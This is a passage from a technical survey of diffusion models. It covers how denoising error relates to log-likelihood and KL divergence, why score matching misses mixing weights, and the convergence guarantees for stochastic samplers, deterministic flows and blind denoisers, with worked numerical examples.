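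At γ = 0.1 the model's denoiser has an error above 1, so always returning zero would give a smaller error. At γ = 10 its error is only about 5% above the minimum, but the excess at γ above 10 contributes 0.026 nats because it covers a long range. Exchanging the two variances changes the area to 3 − ln 4. Half of that is 0.81 nats, the other value of the divergence given earlier.

*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the identity as an integral over σ of the excess error times σ⁻³, so errors at low noise count more. An excess error of 0.001 at every noise level between σ = 1 and σ = 2 adds 0.0004 nats to the divergence, while the same excess between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.02 adds 3.75 nats.

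### The condition on the denoiser

Verdú's identity requires the denoiser to be the posterior mean for the same q at every noise level. Ordinary training does not enforce this. A posterior mean has a symmetric Jacobian with no negative eigenvalues, but a network's Jacobian need not meet either condition. Even a network that meets both at each noise level could match one distribution at high noise and a different one at low noise.

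With an imperfect denoiser, the formula for discrete data can give values that are not the probabilities of any distribution q. For example, suppose the data are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the denoiser returns zero when γ is below 1 and the true posterior mean otherwise. Half the area under its error curve is about 0.86 for either value, so the formula gives each a "probability" of exp(−0.86), or about 0.42. The two add up to about 0.85 instead of 1.

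The probabilities computed from a denoiser's errors can add up to less than one over all possible data points, but never to more. For any data distribution, the denoiser's average error is at least the minimum possible, so the average computed −log P is at least the entropy of the data. If the computed probabilities added up to more than one, data drawn in proportion to them would have an average −log P below their entropy, which is impossible. A denoiser that matches no distribution can therefore make the data look less probable on average than they are, but not more probable.

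Aharoni and Pfister (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models*, put the identity in a form that researchers can measure. Adding the entropy of discrete data to both sides of Verdú's identity removes the unknown minimum error:

average of −log q(x) = ½ ∫ mse_q(γ) dγ

The left side is the log loss of the model on the data. Aharoni and Pfister prove a general version that also covers other corruptions, such as masked tokens. They say that the equality requires one consistent q, that their own training does not enforce this, and that they use the area as a stand-in for the log loss. They also tested it on artificial sequences whose entropy they could calculate. With Gaussian noise, the estimate from a trained network was higher than the true entropy, and the gap grew with the number of possible symbols.

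### The variational bound

Before anyone applied the I-MMSE relation to diffusion models, the justification for training them on denoising error was a variational bound. The probability that a model's chain of denoising steps ends at a given x is an integral over all the noisy versions in between, which is impractical to compute. The variational bound is an upper bound on −log p(x) that involves only quantities that are easy to estimate by sampling.

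The bound has a term for the start of the chain, where the noisiest version of x may still differ slightly from pure noise. It has another for the end, where the model must produce x from its least noisy version. The rest is a sum of denoising errors, one for each step in between.

To see this, take a step from signal-to-noise ratio γ to γ + δ, and scale the noisy data so that the noise always has variance 1. If x is known, the next version in the chain follows a bell curve with variance δ/(γ + δ), whose centre depends on x. The model does not know x, so it uses the same bell curve with the denoiser's estimate f(y) in place of x. This moves the centre by δ/√(γ + δ) times ‖x − f(y)‖. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance, which here is

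½ δ ‖x − f(y)‖²

Summed over many small steps, this becomes half the area under the denoiser's error curve. The variational bound is thus a denoising loss that weights each interval of γ by its length. Kong and colleagues credit this observation to *Variational Diffusion Models* (Kingma, Salimans and co-authors, 2021). They add that, as far as they know, nobody had connected diffusion models with the I-MMSE relation before.

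For discrete data, the two end terms vanish as the chain extends to all values of γ. The bound then equals the area formula for −log P(x), except that the network's error replaces the minimum error. This also accounts for the missing probability in the two-valued example. The chain does generate +1 and −1 with probabilities that add up to one, but the area is only an upper bound on the negative logarithm of each. (The same reasoning yields an inequality between excess error and KL divergence that holds for any denoiser.)

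For continuous data, the bound is awkward to use at very low noise because the last-step term and the summed denoising errors grow without limit in opposite directions, and a researcher would have to estimate each separately. Subtracting a Gaussian reference avoids this problem.

A real chain has a finite number of steps, and each uses the error at its noisier end. Since the minimum error falls as γ rises, these steps overestimate the area under the error curve. Reeves and Pfister (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Proofs for Diffusion Sampling*, show that with optimal denoisers, half the overestimate equals the KL divergence between the true chain of noisy versions and the generated one. This divergence is at most half the largest step in γ times the total variance of the data.

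Researchers often weight the noise levels differently than the bound does. Kong and colleagues point out that this would make no difference if the network reached the minimum error at every level, since minimizing the error at each level is a separate problem. Otherwise, the weights influence which noise levels have error above the minimum.

### A test on photographs

Kong and colleagues compared the variational bound and the area formula as ways of computing probabilities on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs. They applied both methods to two existing diffusion models, DDPM from 2020 and its successor Improved DDPM from 2021. They then fine-tuned both networks directly on the area formula and repeated the evaluation. The variational bounds used 4,000 steps. The area formula needed errors at only 100 noise levels for densities and 1,000 for discrete probabilities,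 and a computer can evaluate these errors in parallel.

The results, published in 2023, are in bits per dimension, where lower is better. The density figures are negative because pixel values range only from −1 to 1, which makes the density exceed one.

| Denoiser | Density, variational | Density, area | Discrete, variational | Discrete, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | −3.44 | −3.56 | 3.37 | 3.68 |
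| Improved DDPM | −3.58 | −4.09 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| DDPM, fine-tuned | −3.51 | −3.84 | 3.45 | 3.48 |
| Improved DDPM, fine-tuned | −3.55 | −4.28 | 3.14 | 3.15 |
| Best available at each noise level | | −4.29 | | 2.90 |

The area formula gives better density scores in every row, but the comparison overstates its advantage before fine-tuning. Spreading a discrete probability evenly over the width of a pixel value turns it into a density and subtracts about 7 bits. Converted this way, the discrete variational bounds for the two original models are −3.62 and −4.05, about as good as the area formula's −3.56 and −4.09. The area formula is clearly better only after fine-tuning, which mostly reduced the error at low noise. Kong and colleagues argue from the error curves that their networks do not inflate the density scores by placing tall spikes on the permitted pixel values.

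For discrete probabilities, the variational bound is lower for all four networks. The area formula assumes a denoiser that uses the gaps between permitted pixel values, which these networks do not do by themselves. The discrete area figures in the table therefore include an added function that pulls each estimate towards the nearest permitted value.

The formula is exact for the best denoiser, but with a real network it gives only an upper bound on the average −log P(x), as the variational method does. Neither bound is always tighter. The same trained Improved DDPM network scores 2.94 by one method and 3.16 by the other, a difference of nearly 700 bits per photograph.

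The last row of the table uses whichever denoiser had the lowest error at each noise level. This is valid because the area formula uses the smallest error at each level, whichever network achieves it. The result, 2.90, is the lowest discrete figure in the table, and so the table's tightest upper bound on the entropy of the photographs. But the combination switches between networks as the noise changes, and these may not be posterior means for a single distribution, so Verdú's identity does not convert the combination's excess error into a KL divergence.

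## Is good denoising at a single noise level enough?

Verdú's identity requires the excess error at every noise level, but the exact denoiser at a single noise level is enough to recover the data distribution. Integrating the score gives the blurred density, and the Gaussian blur can then be undone because it multiplies the density's component at each frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is never zero. Two different distributions therefore have different posterior mean functions at every σ above zero.

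Both steps of the reconstruction can be unstable, meaning that a small error in the denoiser can cause a large error in the distribution. Undoing the blur magnifies errors in fine detail. At σ = 1, it multiplies any error with a wavelength of 1 by about 370 million. Integrating the score can be unstable because comparing the densities of two separate clusters requires integrating along a path between them, through a region where noisy data almost never fall. Mean squared error weights each input by its probability, so a denoiser's mistakes in that region add almost nothing to its mean squared error, but they enter the integral in full.

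### Two points in the wrong proportions

Suppose the data are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence from the data to the model is ½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats.

For a noisy input y, the log odds of +1 against −1 are 2y/σ² plus the prior log odds, which are zero for the true distribution and ln 9, or about 2.2, for the model. At σ = 0.2, the first term is about 50 for an input near +1, so adding 2.2 has no visible effect on the posterior mean. The posterior mean is tanh(25y) under the true distribution and tanh(25y + 1.1) under the model. These differ noticeably only when y is within about 0.1 of zero. Roughly three in a million noisy inputs fall in that range, so the model's excess error is only about 0.0000006.

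The model's error in the proportions lies entirely in that gap. The integrals of the two scores from −1 to +1 differ by ln 9, which is the model's error in the log ratio of the two probabilities.

As the noise level σ increases, a denoiser's output depends less on the observation and more on the prior. As σ grows without limit, each denoiser's output approaches the mean of its own distribution, which is 0 for the data and 0.8 for the model, so the excess error approaches 0.8² = 0.64.

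| σ | Excess error | KL divergence after blurring by σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0000006 | 0.511 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.246 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.077 |

By Verdú's identity, the last column is also the part of the total divergence that comes from noise levels above σ. Noise levels below 0.2 contribute less than a millionth of a nat, so the wrong proportions are detectable only at higher noise levels.

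Other mistakes are hard to detect at high noise. A second model, in which the data are always 0, has infinite KL divergence, but its excess error at σ = 10 is only 0.01, because the best denoiser's output is also usually within about 0.2 of zero. At σ = 0.2, the excess error is almost 1.

Luo and Hashemi (2026), in *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression*, prove a version of both failures. In their setting, each data point follows one of two straight lines with opposite slopes, and both the slope and the proportions are unknown. At any fixed noise level, the gradient of the loss with respect to the proportions approaches zero as the true lines move apart. In the limit of high noise, the loss depends only on the average of the two lines, so slopes of ±2 in proportions 0.75 and 0.25 give the same loss as slopes of ±4 in proportions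 0.625 and 0.375, because both average to a slope of 1.

### Blindness to mixing weights

Researchers found this problem in score matching before they studied it in diffusion models. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes score matching as "completely blind" to the relative mass of two disconnected components. As a workaround, it suggests clustering the data, fitting a model to each cluster, and weighting each model by the number of samples in its cluster.

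Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, analysed mixtures of two bell curves, which is also what the two-point data become after blurring. As the curves move apart relative to their width, the score at any point except the midpoint tends to the score of the nearer curve alone, whatever the weights. They compared scores using the Fisher divergence, which is half the mean squared difference between two scores. Between an even mixture and one with weights 0.1 and 0.9, it was 0.000000038. It was still only 0.000000055 when all the data came from one curve but the model put half its probability on a second, distant curve. They add that such a model may remain suitable for denoising. Its denoising error really is low, but that doesn't show that its weights are right.

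*Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, Barber and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes differences between densities that don't affect the score at all from those whose effect is too small to detect numerically. If two densities are positive on the same connected region, a score error of zero implies that they are equal. If the region consists of separate pieces, reweighting the pieces doesn't change the score. Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere, so at any σ above zero different weights give different scores, but the difference becomes too small to detect in practice as σ approaches zero.

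Zhang and colleagues filled the gaps by mixing samples from a broad Gaussian into the data. They then fitted the combined density and subtracted the Gaussian. On a mixture of four separate clusters in the plane, this reduced the KL divergence from 3.52 to 0.17.

### How much a gap costs

Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, relate the score error to the KL divergence through an inequality:

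KL(p‖q) ≤ C(q) E‖∇log p − ∇log q‖²

Here C(q) is the log-Sobolev constant of the model's distribution q. For a single Gaussian of variance v, it is v/2, so a small score error guarantees a small divergence. In the two-point example at σ = 0.2, each blurred point alone has a constant of 0.02. But for the model's whole mixture, the squared score error is about 0.0004 and the divergence is 0.51, so the mixture's constant must be at least 1,300.

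The constant is large when the distribution has what Koehler and colleagues call a sparse cut, a boundary that divides the probability into two sizeable parts with very little probability near it, like the neck of an hourglass. The isoperimetric constant measures how sparse the worst cut is by comparing the probability of the smaller part with the probability along the boundary.

Koehler and colleagues then asked how much precision score matching loses compared with maximum likelihood when the sample is large. They considered models whose log density is a weighted sum of fixed functions. If those functions are smooth and the distribution has no sparse cut, score matching is not much less precise. If there is a sparse cut, one can add a function to the model that shifts probability across the cut. The variance of the score matching estimate, relative to that of maximum likelihood, then grows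 at least in proportion to the isoperimetric constant. For a density with two peaks at −a and a, their lower bound on this ratio grows like exp(a²/8), so moving the peaks from ±4 to ±8 raises the bound about 400-fold.

In simulations with 100,000 samples, score matching became far less accurate than maximum likelihood as the peaks moved apart. When Koehler and colleagues removed the added function, which could shift probability between the peaks, the two methods performed about equally well. So a gap in the data makes score matching less accurate only if the model can assign the wrong proportions to the peaks.

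A neural network can denoise well at a single noise level and still learn the wrong distribution. Koehler and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on two distant Gaussians. It learned the shape of each Gaussian almost perfectly but gave them the wrong mixture weights, even though its test loss was near its minimum. The error was not due to a small training set, because they drew fresh samples throughout training.

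### A mixture of two scales in 1,000 dimensions

Modes can be separate even if they have the same centre. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) uses an equal mixture of two 1,000-dimensional Gaussians, both centred on the origin, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. In so many dimensions, the length of a Gaussian vector hardly varies. The data therefore lie close to two spheres, with radii of about 32 and 126, and almost nothing lies between them.

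Guth and colleagues trained a small network on 100,000 samples to output an energy, using only the denoising loss. The gradient of this energy was accurate near both spheres. The energy itself was wrong, even after they adjusted its overall constant, because the energy difference between the spheres was arbitrary and changed when they retrained the network from a different random initialisation.

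This network was trained at noise levels from 0.1 to 10, so training at many noise levels does not by itself fix the problem. The denoising loss constrains the slope of the energy at each noise level separately, but it does not relate the energy at low noise to the energy at high noise. Guth and colleagues got the correct energy when they added a second loss for how the energy changes with the noise level.

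Proportions are also hard to read from an energy because they contribute so little to it. Typical energies on the two spheres differ by about 1,386 nats because the outer sphere's data fill a much larger volume. Changing the weights from equal to 0.9 and 0.1 would alter that difference by only 2.2 nats. Guth and colleagues estimate an energy error of about 0.1 decibels per dimension for their model of 64 by 64 pixel photographs, but getting the frequencies of different kinds of image right to within 10% would take a precision of about 0.0002.

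### Where the modes merge

Noise widens each mode but doesn't change its weight. Once the modes overlap, many noisy inputs could have come from either one, and the posterior mean for those inputs depends on the modes' relative weights. The score at these noise levels therefore determines the relative weights.

In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) study mixtures of two round Gaussians of equal width. They prove that the squared score error, averaged over the noise levels of a standard diffusion model, is at least a positive constant times the squared error in the mixture weight. Their lower bound for the constant does not depend on the number of dimensions.

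Noisier samples contain less information about the weights, as Dennehy and colleagues point out. In the table above, the divergence between data and model falls from 0.511 to 0.246 as σ rises from 0.2 to 1. But the score becomes more sensitive to the weights as noise increases, so denoising reveals more about them. At low noise, anyone could estimate the weights by counting the samples in each mode, but the score depends on those counts only in the gap.

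The statistical penalty found by Koehler and colleagues disappears when the loss includes all noise levels. *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard conditions, minimising the summed denoising loss is as precise as maximum likelihood in the limit of large samples. The proof uses a form of the area formula for log probabilities. *Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation* (Lütke Schwienhorst, Klein and Lederer, 2026) bounds the error for finite samples from a mixture of two Gaussians when only the mixing weight is unknown. The bound for plain score matching worsens as the modes separate, but the bound for denoising does not, provided the noise range extends far enough.

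The average score error must also give enough weight to the noise levels where the modes merge. Dennehy and colleagues tested this on encoded images of handwritten ones and eights, of which 40% were ones. With an ordinary noise schedule, the share of ones among the generated images was within 1% of the correct value. When they changed the schedule to make the average score error ten times less sensitive to this share, the share was off by 31%, although individual images looked about as good as before.

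According to *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026), a learned energy can give the modes the right relative weights at high noise but the wrong ones at lower noise levels, where the modes are still separate. Matching the second derivatives of the log density as well does not help, because they are as insensitive to these weights as the first derivatives are.

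### Reading a benchmark figure

Suppose researchers test two denoisers on the same images at the same noise level. The unknown minimum error is the same for both, so the one with the lower error is closer on average to the posterior mean at that noise level.

A model that denoises better at one noise level can still have a worse distribution. For the two-point data, the model with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an excess error of 0.0000006 at σ = 0.2. A model with equal probabilities but points at ±1.1 has an excess error of 0.01, more than 10,000 times as large. After blurring by the same σ, however, the first model's KL divergence is 0.51, while the second's is only about 0.13. At σ = 1, the first model has the larger excess error, 0.34 compared with 0.01.

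A low error at low noise is mainly evidence that the denoiser has learned where the data lie. According to *When Scores Learn Geometry*, when data lie on a thin surface and the noise level σ is small, the score's information about the surface is stronger, by a factor of order 1/σ², than its information about how the data are distributed along that surface. For photographs, a low error at low noise is therefore evidence that the denoiser has learned edges and textures, but only weak evidence that it has learned how often each kind of scene occurs. A low error at high noise is evidence that it has learned averages and broad proportions, but doesn't show whether it has learned fine detail.

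Koehler and colleagues' inequality can turn the denoising error at a single noise level into a bound on the KL divergence, but it also requires the minimum possible error and the log-Sobolev constant of the model's blurred distribution. Nobody knows either value for photographs, and the bound would apply only to the blurred distributions.

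## Does a nearly optimal denoiser generate the right distribution?

Diffusion models remove noise in many small steps because a single step, even with the best denoiser, does not give the right distribution.

### One step is not enough

The best denoiser's outputs are averages, so they vary less than the data. In the Gaussian example with data variance 4 and noise variance 1, the noisy data have variance 5 and the best denoiser multiplies them by 0.8, so its outputs have variance 0.64 × 5 = 3.2. The other 0.8 of the data variance is the minimum error. For any data, the total variance is the variance of the best denoiser's outputs plus the minimum error. For data that are +1 or −1, the outputs tanh(y) are spread over the whole interval between −1 and +1, where there are no data.

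If the aim is to get the distribution right, it can be better to move less far. Beyler and Bach (2025), in *Optimal Denoising in Score-Based Generative Models*, study "half denoising", which Hyvärinen introduced in 2025. It stops midway between y and m(y). Liang (2025), in *Distributional Shrinkage I*, arrives at the same halfway map from the theory of optimal transport, and adds a correction that uses further derivatives of the log density:

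y + (σ²/2) ∇log p_σ(y) − (σ⁴/8) ∇[½‖∇log p_σ(y)‖² + tr ∇²log p_σ(y)]

In the Gaussian example all these maps multiply y by a constant:

| Map | Multiplier | Variance of outputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Half denoising | 0.9 | 4.05 | 0.85 |
| Half denoising with Liang's correction | 0.895 | 4.005 | 0.845 |
| Full denoising | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Full denoising has the lowest error, but the other two denoisers come much closer to the right variance.

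Beyler and Bach measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that the outputs would have to move to match the data distribution. For sufficiently smooth densities and small σ, they prove that this distance is of order σ² after full denoising and σ⁴ after half denoising. Liang proves that the corrected map reproduces the averages of smooth functions to order σ⁶, even for many kinds of non-Gaussian noise. In the Gaussian case at low noise, full denoising brings the distribution no closer to the data, to leading order, than leaving the noise in.

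The ranking can reverse for data without a smooth density. If every data point is 0, full denoising returns exactly 0, while half denoising leaves noise of standard deviation σ/2. If the data lie on a flat surface in a higher-dimensional space, full denoising removes all the noise perpendicular to the surface but shrinks the variation along it. Half denoising gets the variation along the surface nearly right but leaves half the perpendicular noise. Beyler and Bach show that full denoising does better when the surface has few enough dimensions relative to the space. Such a surface describes photographs more plausibly than a smooth density does.

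No map in the table can turn nearly pure noise into samples from the data distribution. In the Gaussian example with σ = 100, the data has variance 4, but full denoising gives outputs with variance 0.0016 and half denoising gives outputs with variance about 2,500.

### Reverse diffusion

Reverse diffusion avoids this problem by removing a little noise at a time. It is based on a forward process that starts from a data point and adds tiny independent Gaussian increments, so that the noise variance σ² grows from zero until it swamps the data. At each moment the distribution of the result is the smoothed density p_σ. (Many models also shrink the data as the noise grows, to keep the total variance constant. This only rescales the process.)

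To run the process backwards, suppose the latest increment of noise had variance δ and we know only the resulting point y. Finding the point before the increment is another denoising problem, in which the slightly less noisy data plays the role of clean data. By the score formula, the average of the possible earlier points is y + δ∇log p_σ(y). For small δ, these points approximately follow a bell curve of variance δ around that average, so we can draw an earlier point by moving to the average and adding fresh noise of variance δ. Anderson proved in 1982 that this reversal is exact in the limit of small increments.

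The score is the only unknown, and a trained denoiser f supplies it as (f(y) − y)/σ². The algorithm is then:

1. Choose a decreasing list of noise levels, from a very large σ to a small positive one.
2. Draw a starting point y from a Gaussian with the largest noise level as its standard deviation.
3. To lower the noise variance from σ² to σ² − δ, replace y by y + (δ/σ²)(f(y) − y) + √δ z, where z is fresh standard Gaussian noise.
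4. Repeat until the last noise level, and return y or denoise it once more.

Each step moves y a fraction δ/σ² of the way towards the denoiser's output. This removes about 2δ of noise variance, and the fresh noise adds δ back.

In the Gaussian example, going from σ = 1 to zero in one such step gives outputs of variance 4.2. Ten equal steps in σ² give 4.02, and the variance tends to 4 as the steps shrink. Without the fresh noise, the same small steps would give 3.2, the same variance as a single full denoising.

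### An upper bound on the KL divergence

A real denoiser is imperfect, and its mistakes could conceivably compound over hundreds of steps. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, proved a limit on the damage. Let q be the distribution that the sampler generates in the limit of small steps, and let s(y) be the score computed from the denoiser. Then

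KL(p‖q) ≤ KL(noisiest data ‖ starting noise) + ½ ∫ E‖s(y) − ∇log p_σ(y)‖² d(σ²)

The proof compares sequences of noisy versions, from the starting noise to the final sample. From a given y, the exact reversal and the model's sampler each draw the next version from a bell curve of variance δ. The centres of the two bell curves differ by δ times the difference between the two scores. The KL divergence between the curves is therefore ½δ‖s(y) − ∇log p_σ(y)‖², by the same formula as for the variational bound.

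The divergence between the two whole sequences is the divergence at the start plus the sum of the average divergences at each step. Girsanov's theorem gives this sum in the continuous limit. Keeping only the last point of each sequence cannot increase the divergence, so KL(p‖q) is at most the divergence between the sequences.

The bound averages the denoiser's error over noisy versions of real data. At low noise, few of these fall in the gap between two modes, so errors there add little to the bound. Those errors also have little effect on the proportion of samples in each mode, because the sampler selects a mode at higher noise, where the modes still overlap.

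Kadkhodaie and colleagues restate the bound in terms of denoising error. The squared score error is the excess error divided by σ⁴, and d(σ²) is 2σ dσ. If the starting noise is unlimited, the first term disappears and

KL(p‖q) ≤ ∫ [MSE(f, σ) − minimum error at σ] σ⁻³ dσ

Since γ = σ⁻², a small change dσ changes γ by 2σ⁻³ dσ in absolute value. The right side of the bound is therefore ½ ∫ (excess error) dγ, the same integral as in Verdú's identity. By that identity, the bound is an equality when the denoiser is the posterior mean for the same distribution at every noise level.

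### Finite steps and finite noise

A practical sampler has two further sources of error. It starts from a Gaussian instead of from data at the highest noise level, and it holds the denoiser's output fixed during each step.

The starting term is easy to control. Because the KL divergence is convex, this term is at most the mean squared length of the data divided by 2σ², where σ is the largest noise level. For images of 3,072 values with mean square 1, the bound is about 0.15 nats at σ = 100.

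For the second, the limit that Reeves and Pfister proved for optimal denoisers still applies. It is half the largest step in γ times the total variance of the data. An imperfect denoiser adds half the sum, over all steps, of the step's length in γ times the excess error at that step. With equal steps down to σ = 0.1 (γ = 100), it takes about 154,000 steps to bring the step-size limit below 1 nat for the same image. Reeves and Pfister get a much better dependence on the final γ by making the step lengths grow geometrically.

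Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, assumed that the score of every noisy distribution changes at a rate of at most L as y changes. Given an accurate enough score, on the order of L²d/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors, are then enough to bring the total variation distance between the generated and data distributions down to ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The result holds even when the data have many separate modes, which normally makes sampling intractable even if the density is known up to a constant. The remaining difficulty is learning the score. Chen and colleagues point out that known hardness results for learning certain distributions, including mixtures of Gaussians, therefore imply that their scores are hard to estimate too.

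*Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization* (Benton, De Bortoli and colleagues, 2023) drops the smoothness assumption. It shows that, with suitably chosen steps, the number of steps needed for a KL divergence of ε² grows like d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier result without smoothness had d² instead of d. The proof limits how much the best denoiser's output changes within a step, using the fact that as γ rises, the average of the posterior covariance falls at a rate equal to the average of its square. In the Gaussian example, the posterior variance is 4/(1 + 4γ) and its derivative is −16/(1 + 4γ)², which is the negative of the variance squared.

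Taken together, the guarantee needs the following:

- The data have finite variance.
- The excess error, integrated over γ, is small. Benton and colleagues take this as given, and note that it may hide much of the practical difficulty of learning a score in high dimensions.
- The sampler starts with enough noise, takes small enough steps and adds fresh noise at each one.
- The sampler stops at a small positive noise level, and the guarantee compares its output with data blurred by that much noise.

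The last condition is unavoidable for data on a thin surface, because their score grows without limit as σ approaches zero and their KL divergence from any distribution with a density is infinite. Stopping at σ = 0.01 leaves an error of about 0.01 in each pixel value. In Benton and colleagues' bound, the number of steps grows only with the square of the logarithm of 1/σ.

"Nearly optimal" is a strict condition in high dimensions. Suppose a denoiser for images of 3,072 values has an excess error of only 0.1% of the noise variance per value at every σ between 0.01 and 1, and none elsewhere. The integral is 0.001 × 3,072 × ln 100, or about 14 nats. That is less than 0.01 bits per dimension, a tiny difference on a benchmark. But Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2), which is informative only when the KL divergence is below 2 nats. An excess error of one millionth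 of the noise variance per value would lower the bound to about 0.08.

### One denoiser, several distributions

If a denoiser gives the exact posterior means of a distribution at every noise level, we can recover that distribution from them, whichever procedure we use. An imperfect denoiser generally doesn't define a single distribution, so the distribution we get depends on the procedure.

A deterministic flow can replace the sampler above. To lower the noise variance by δ, it moves y by ½δ s(y), half as far as the stochastic sampler, and adds no fresh noise. Half denoising is a single large step of this flow. With the exact score, the flow passes through the same smoothed densities as the stochastic sampler. Researchers like the flow because they can compute the probability density it gives to any image, by tracking how much it stretches or compresses the space around that image, while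 for the stochastic sampler they have only the variational bound.

A small calculation shows how far the procedures can disagree. Take Gaussian data of variance 4 and a denoiser whose correction f(y) − y is 10% too large at every noise level up to σ² = 396. Start both procedures from the correct noisy distribution, which has variance 400, and let the steps become very small:

| Procedure | Variance of outputs | Average log loss above the entropy of the data (nats) |
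|---|---|---|
| Stochastic sampler | 3.34 | 0.009 |
| Deterministic flow | 2.52 | 0.062 |
| Variational bound | | 0.023 |

For the first two, the last column is the KL divergence from the data. The integrated excess error is 0.023, the same as the variational figure. The stochastic sampler's divergence is below this, as the theorem requires, but the flow's is more than twice as large. The stochastic sampler's fresh noise gradually replaces the variation left over from earlier steps, including its mistakes, whereas the flow carries every mistake through to the end.

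Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching*, derived the exact difference. Write q_σ for the flow's own distribution at noise level σ. The flow's divergence is the bound of Song and colleagues plus

½ ∫ E[(s(y) − ∇log p_σ(y)) · (∇log q_σ(y) − s(y))] d(σ²)

This term contains the mismatch between the denoiser's score and the score of the distribution that the flow produces. Training on denoising error does not control that mismatch. In a one-dimensional test with a mixture of Gaussians, a network trained in the usual way produced a flow whose density was clearly wrong in one region.

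Lu and colleagues also proved a bound for the flow, but under much stronger conditions. The score, its Jacobian and the gradient of the Jacobian's trace must all be accurate at every point, and the flow's log density must have bounded second derivatives. An average test error cannot establish any of these conditions. Adding the higher-order errors to the training loss improved the flow's probabilities on both artificial data and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

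The extra term can also be negative. Song and colleagues found that the flow's log loss was below the variational bound in all their experiments with photographs. For their baseline model on CIFAR-10, the flow's log loss was 3.16 bits per dimension and the bound was 3.28. So the flow may well be the better model in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The probability computed from the flow also differs from the probability that the stochastic sampler generates the same image.

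### Denoisers that are not told the noise level

The algorithm so far tells the denoiser the current σ. A blind denoiser receives only the noisy image, after training on a mixture of noise levels. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli used one to generate images in 2020. Their sampler estimates the noise from the size of the denoiser's correction,

σ̂² = ‖f(y) − y‖²/d

and then replaces y by y + h(f(y) − y) + cz, where h is the fraction of the correction to apply and

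c² = [(1 − βh)² − (1 − h)²] σ̂²

The constant β lies between 0 and 1. If the correction removes a fraction h of the noise, the noise level falls by a fraction βh per step under these formulas. The sampler adds no fresh noise when β = 1, and adds more as β decreases. It needs no preset list of noise levels, because its steps automatically get smaller as the estimated noise shrinks. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli presented it as a way of climbing towards highly probable images, with added noise to avoid getting stuck at local peaks, and not as an exact sampling method.

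Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, gave a theory of denoisers that aren't told the noise level. The blind denoiser with the least error averages the posterior means for all noise levels, weighted by how probable each level is given y. When y is a single number, this average can be a poor estimate, since y = 3 might be a clean value near 3 with little noise or a value near 0 with a lot. But when a clean image lies near a low-dimensional surface, almost all directions contain only noise, and averaging the square of the noise over 3,072 of them gives σ² to within about 2.5%. The weights then concentrate on the true noise level, so the blind denoiser nearly equals one that is told the level.

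The guarantee for the stochastic sampler carries over with one additional term for the error in estimating the noise. When the fresh noise is a fixed share of the current noise variance, this term is of order

(k³/d + k⁵/d²) log(σ_max/σ_min)

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest noise levels. The intrinsic dimension k is one plus the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover the data. In experiments with an exactly known two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, blind sampling failed when the surrounding space also had two dimensions and succeeded when it had 500.

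For photographs, the theorem gives at best a qualitative explanation, because the balls in the definition of k have to be extremely small, which makes k large. With noise levels from 4 to 0.05, a ten-dimensional surface of diameter 50 among images of 3,072 values has a k of about 150, so k³/d exceeds 1,000.

Two other results are more directly useful. If training draws noise levels with probability proportional to σ⁻³, the same weight as in the ordinary guarantee, then the amount by which the blind training loss exceeds its minimum equals the denoiser's contribution to the bound, up to a constant factor. When the fresh noise has the right strength, the number of steps needed grows with k instead of d.

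Kadkhodaie and colleagues also compared the two kinds of denoiser on photographs of faces and bedrooms, using networks that were identical except for the noise-level input. Their denoising errors were practically the same at all noise levels, but with about 1,000 steps each, the blind sampler produced better-looking images than a standard sampler with a fixed list of noise levels. Measurements with a separate network showed that the standard sampler's images contained less noise than its list assumed. This probably explains the difference, because its denoiser was removing noise that was no longer there and blurring away detail.

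## Can a denoiser with large errors still generate the right distribution?

The integrated excess error gives an upper bound on the KL divergence but no lower bound. In two or more dimensions, a denoiser can have a very large error and still generate exactly the right distribution.

Take two-dimensional standard Gaussian data. After adding noise of variance σ², the noisy density is a round Gaussian with variance 1 + σ² in each coordinate, and its score is −y/(1 + σ²). Now add an error at right angles to y:

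s(y) = −y/(1 + σ²) + c(−y₂, y₁)

The extra term moves each point along a circle around the origin, and the density is constant on that circle. As many points arrive at each place on the circle as leave it, so the density stays the same however fast they move. But the mean squared score error is 2c²(1 + σ²), which grows without limit as c grows. At σ = 1 and c = 10, the corresponding denoiser has a mean squared error of 401, compared with 1 for the best possible denoiser and 2 for one that always returns zero.

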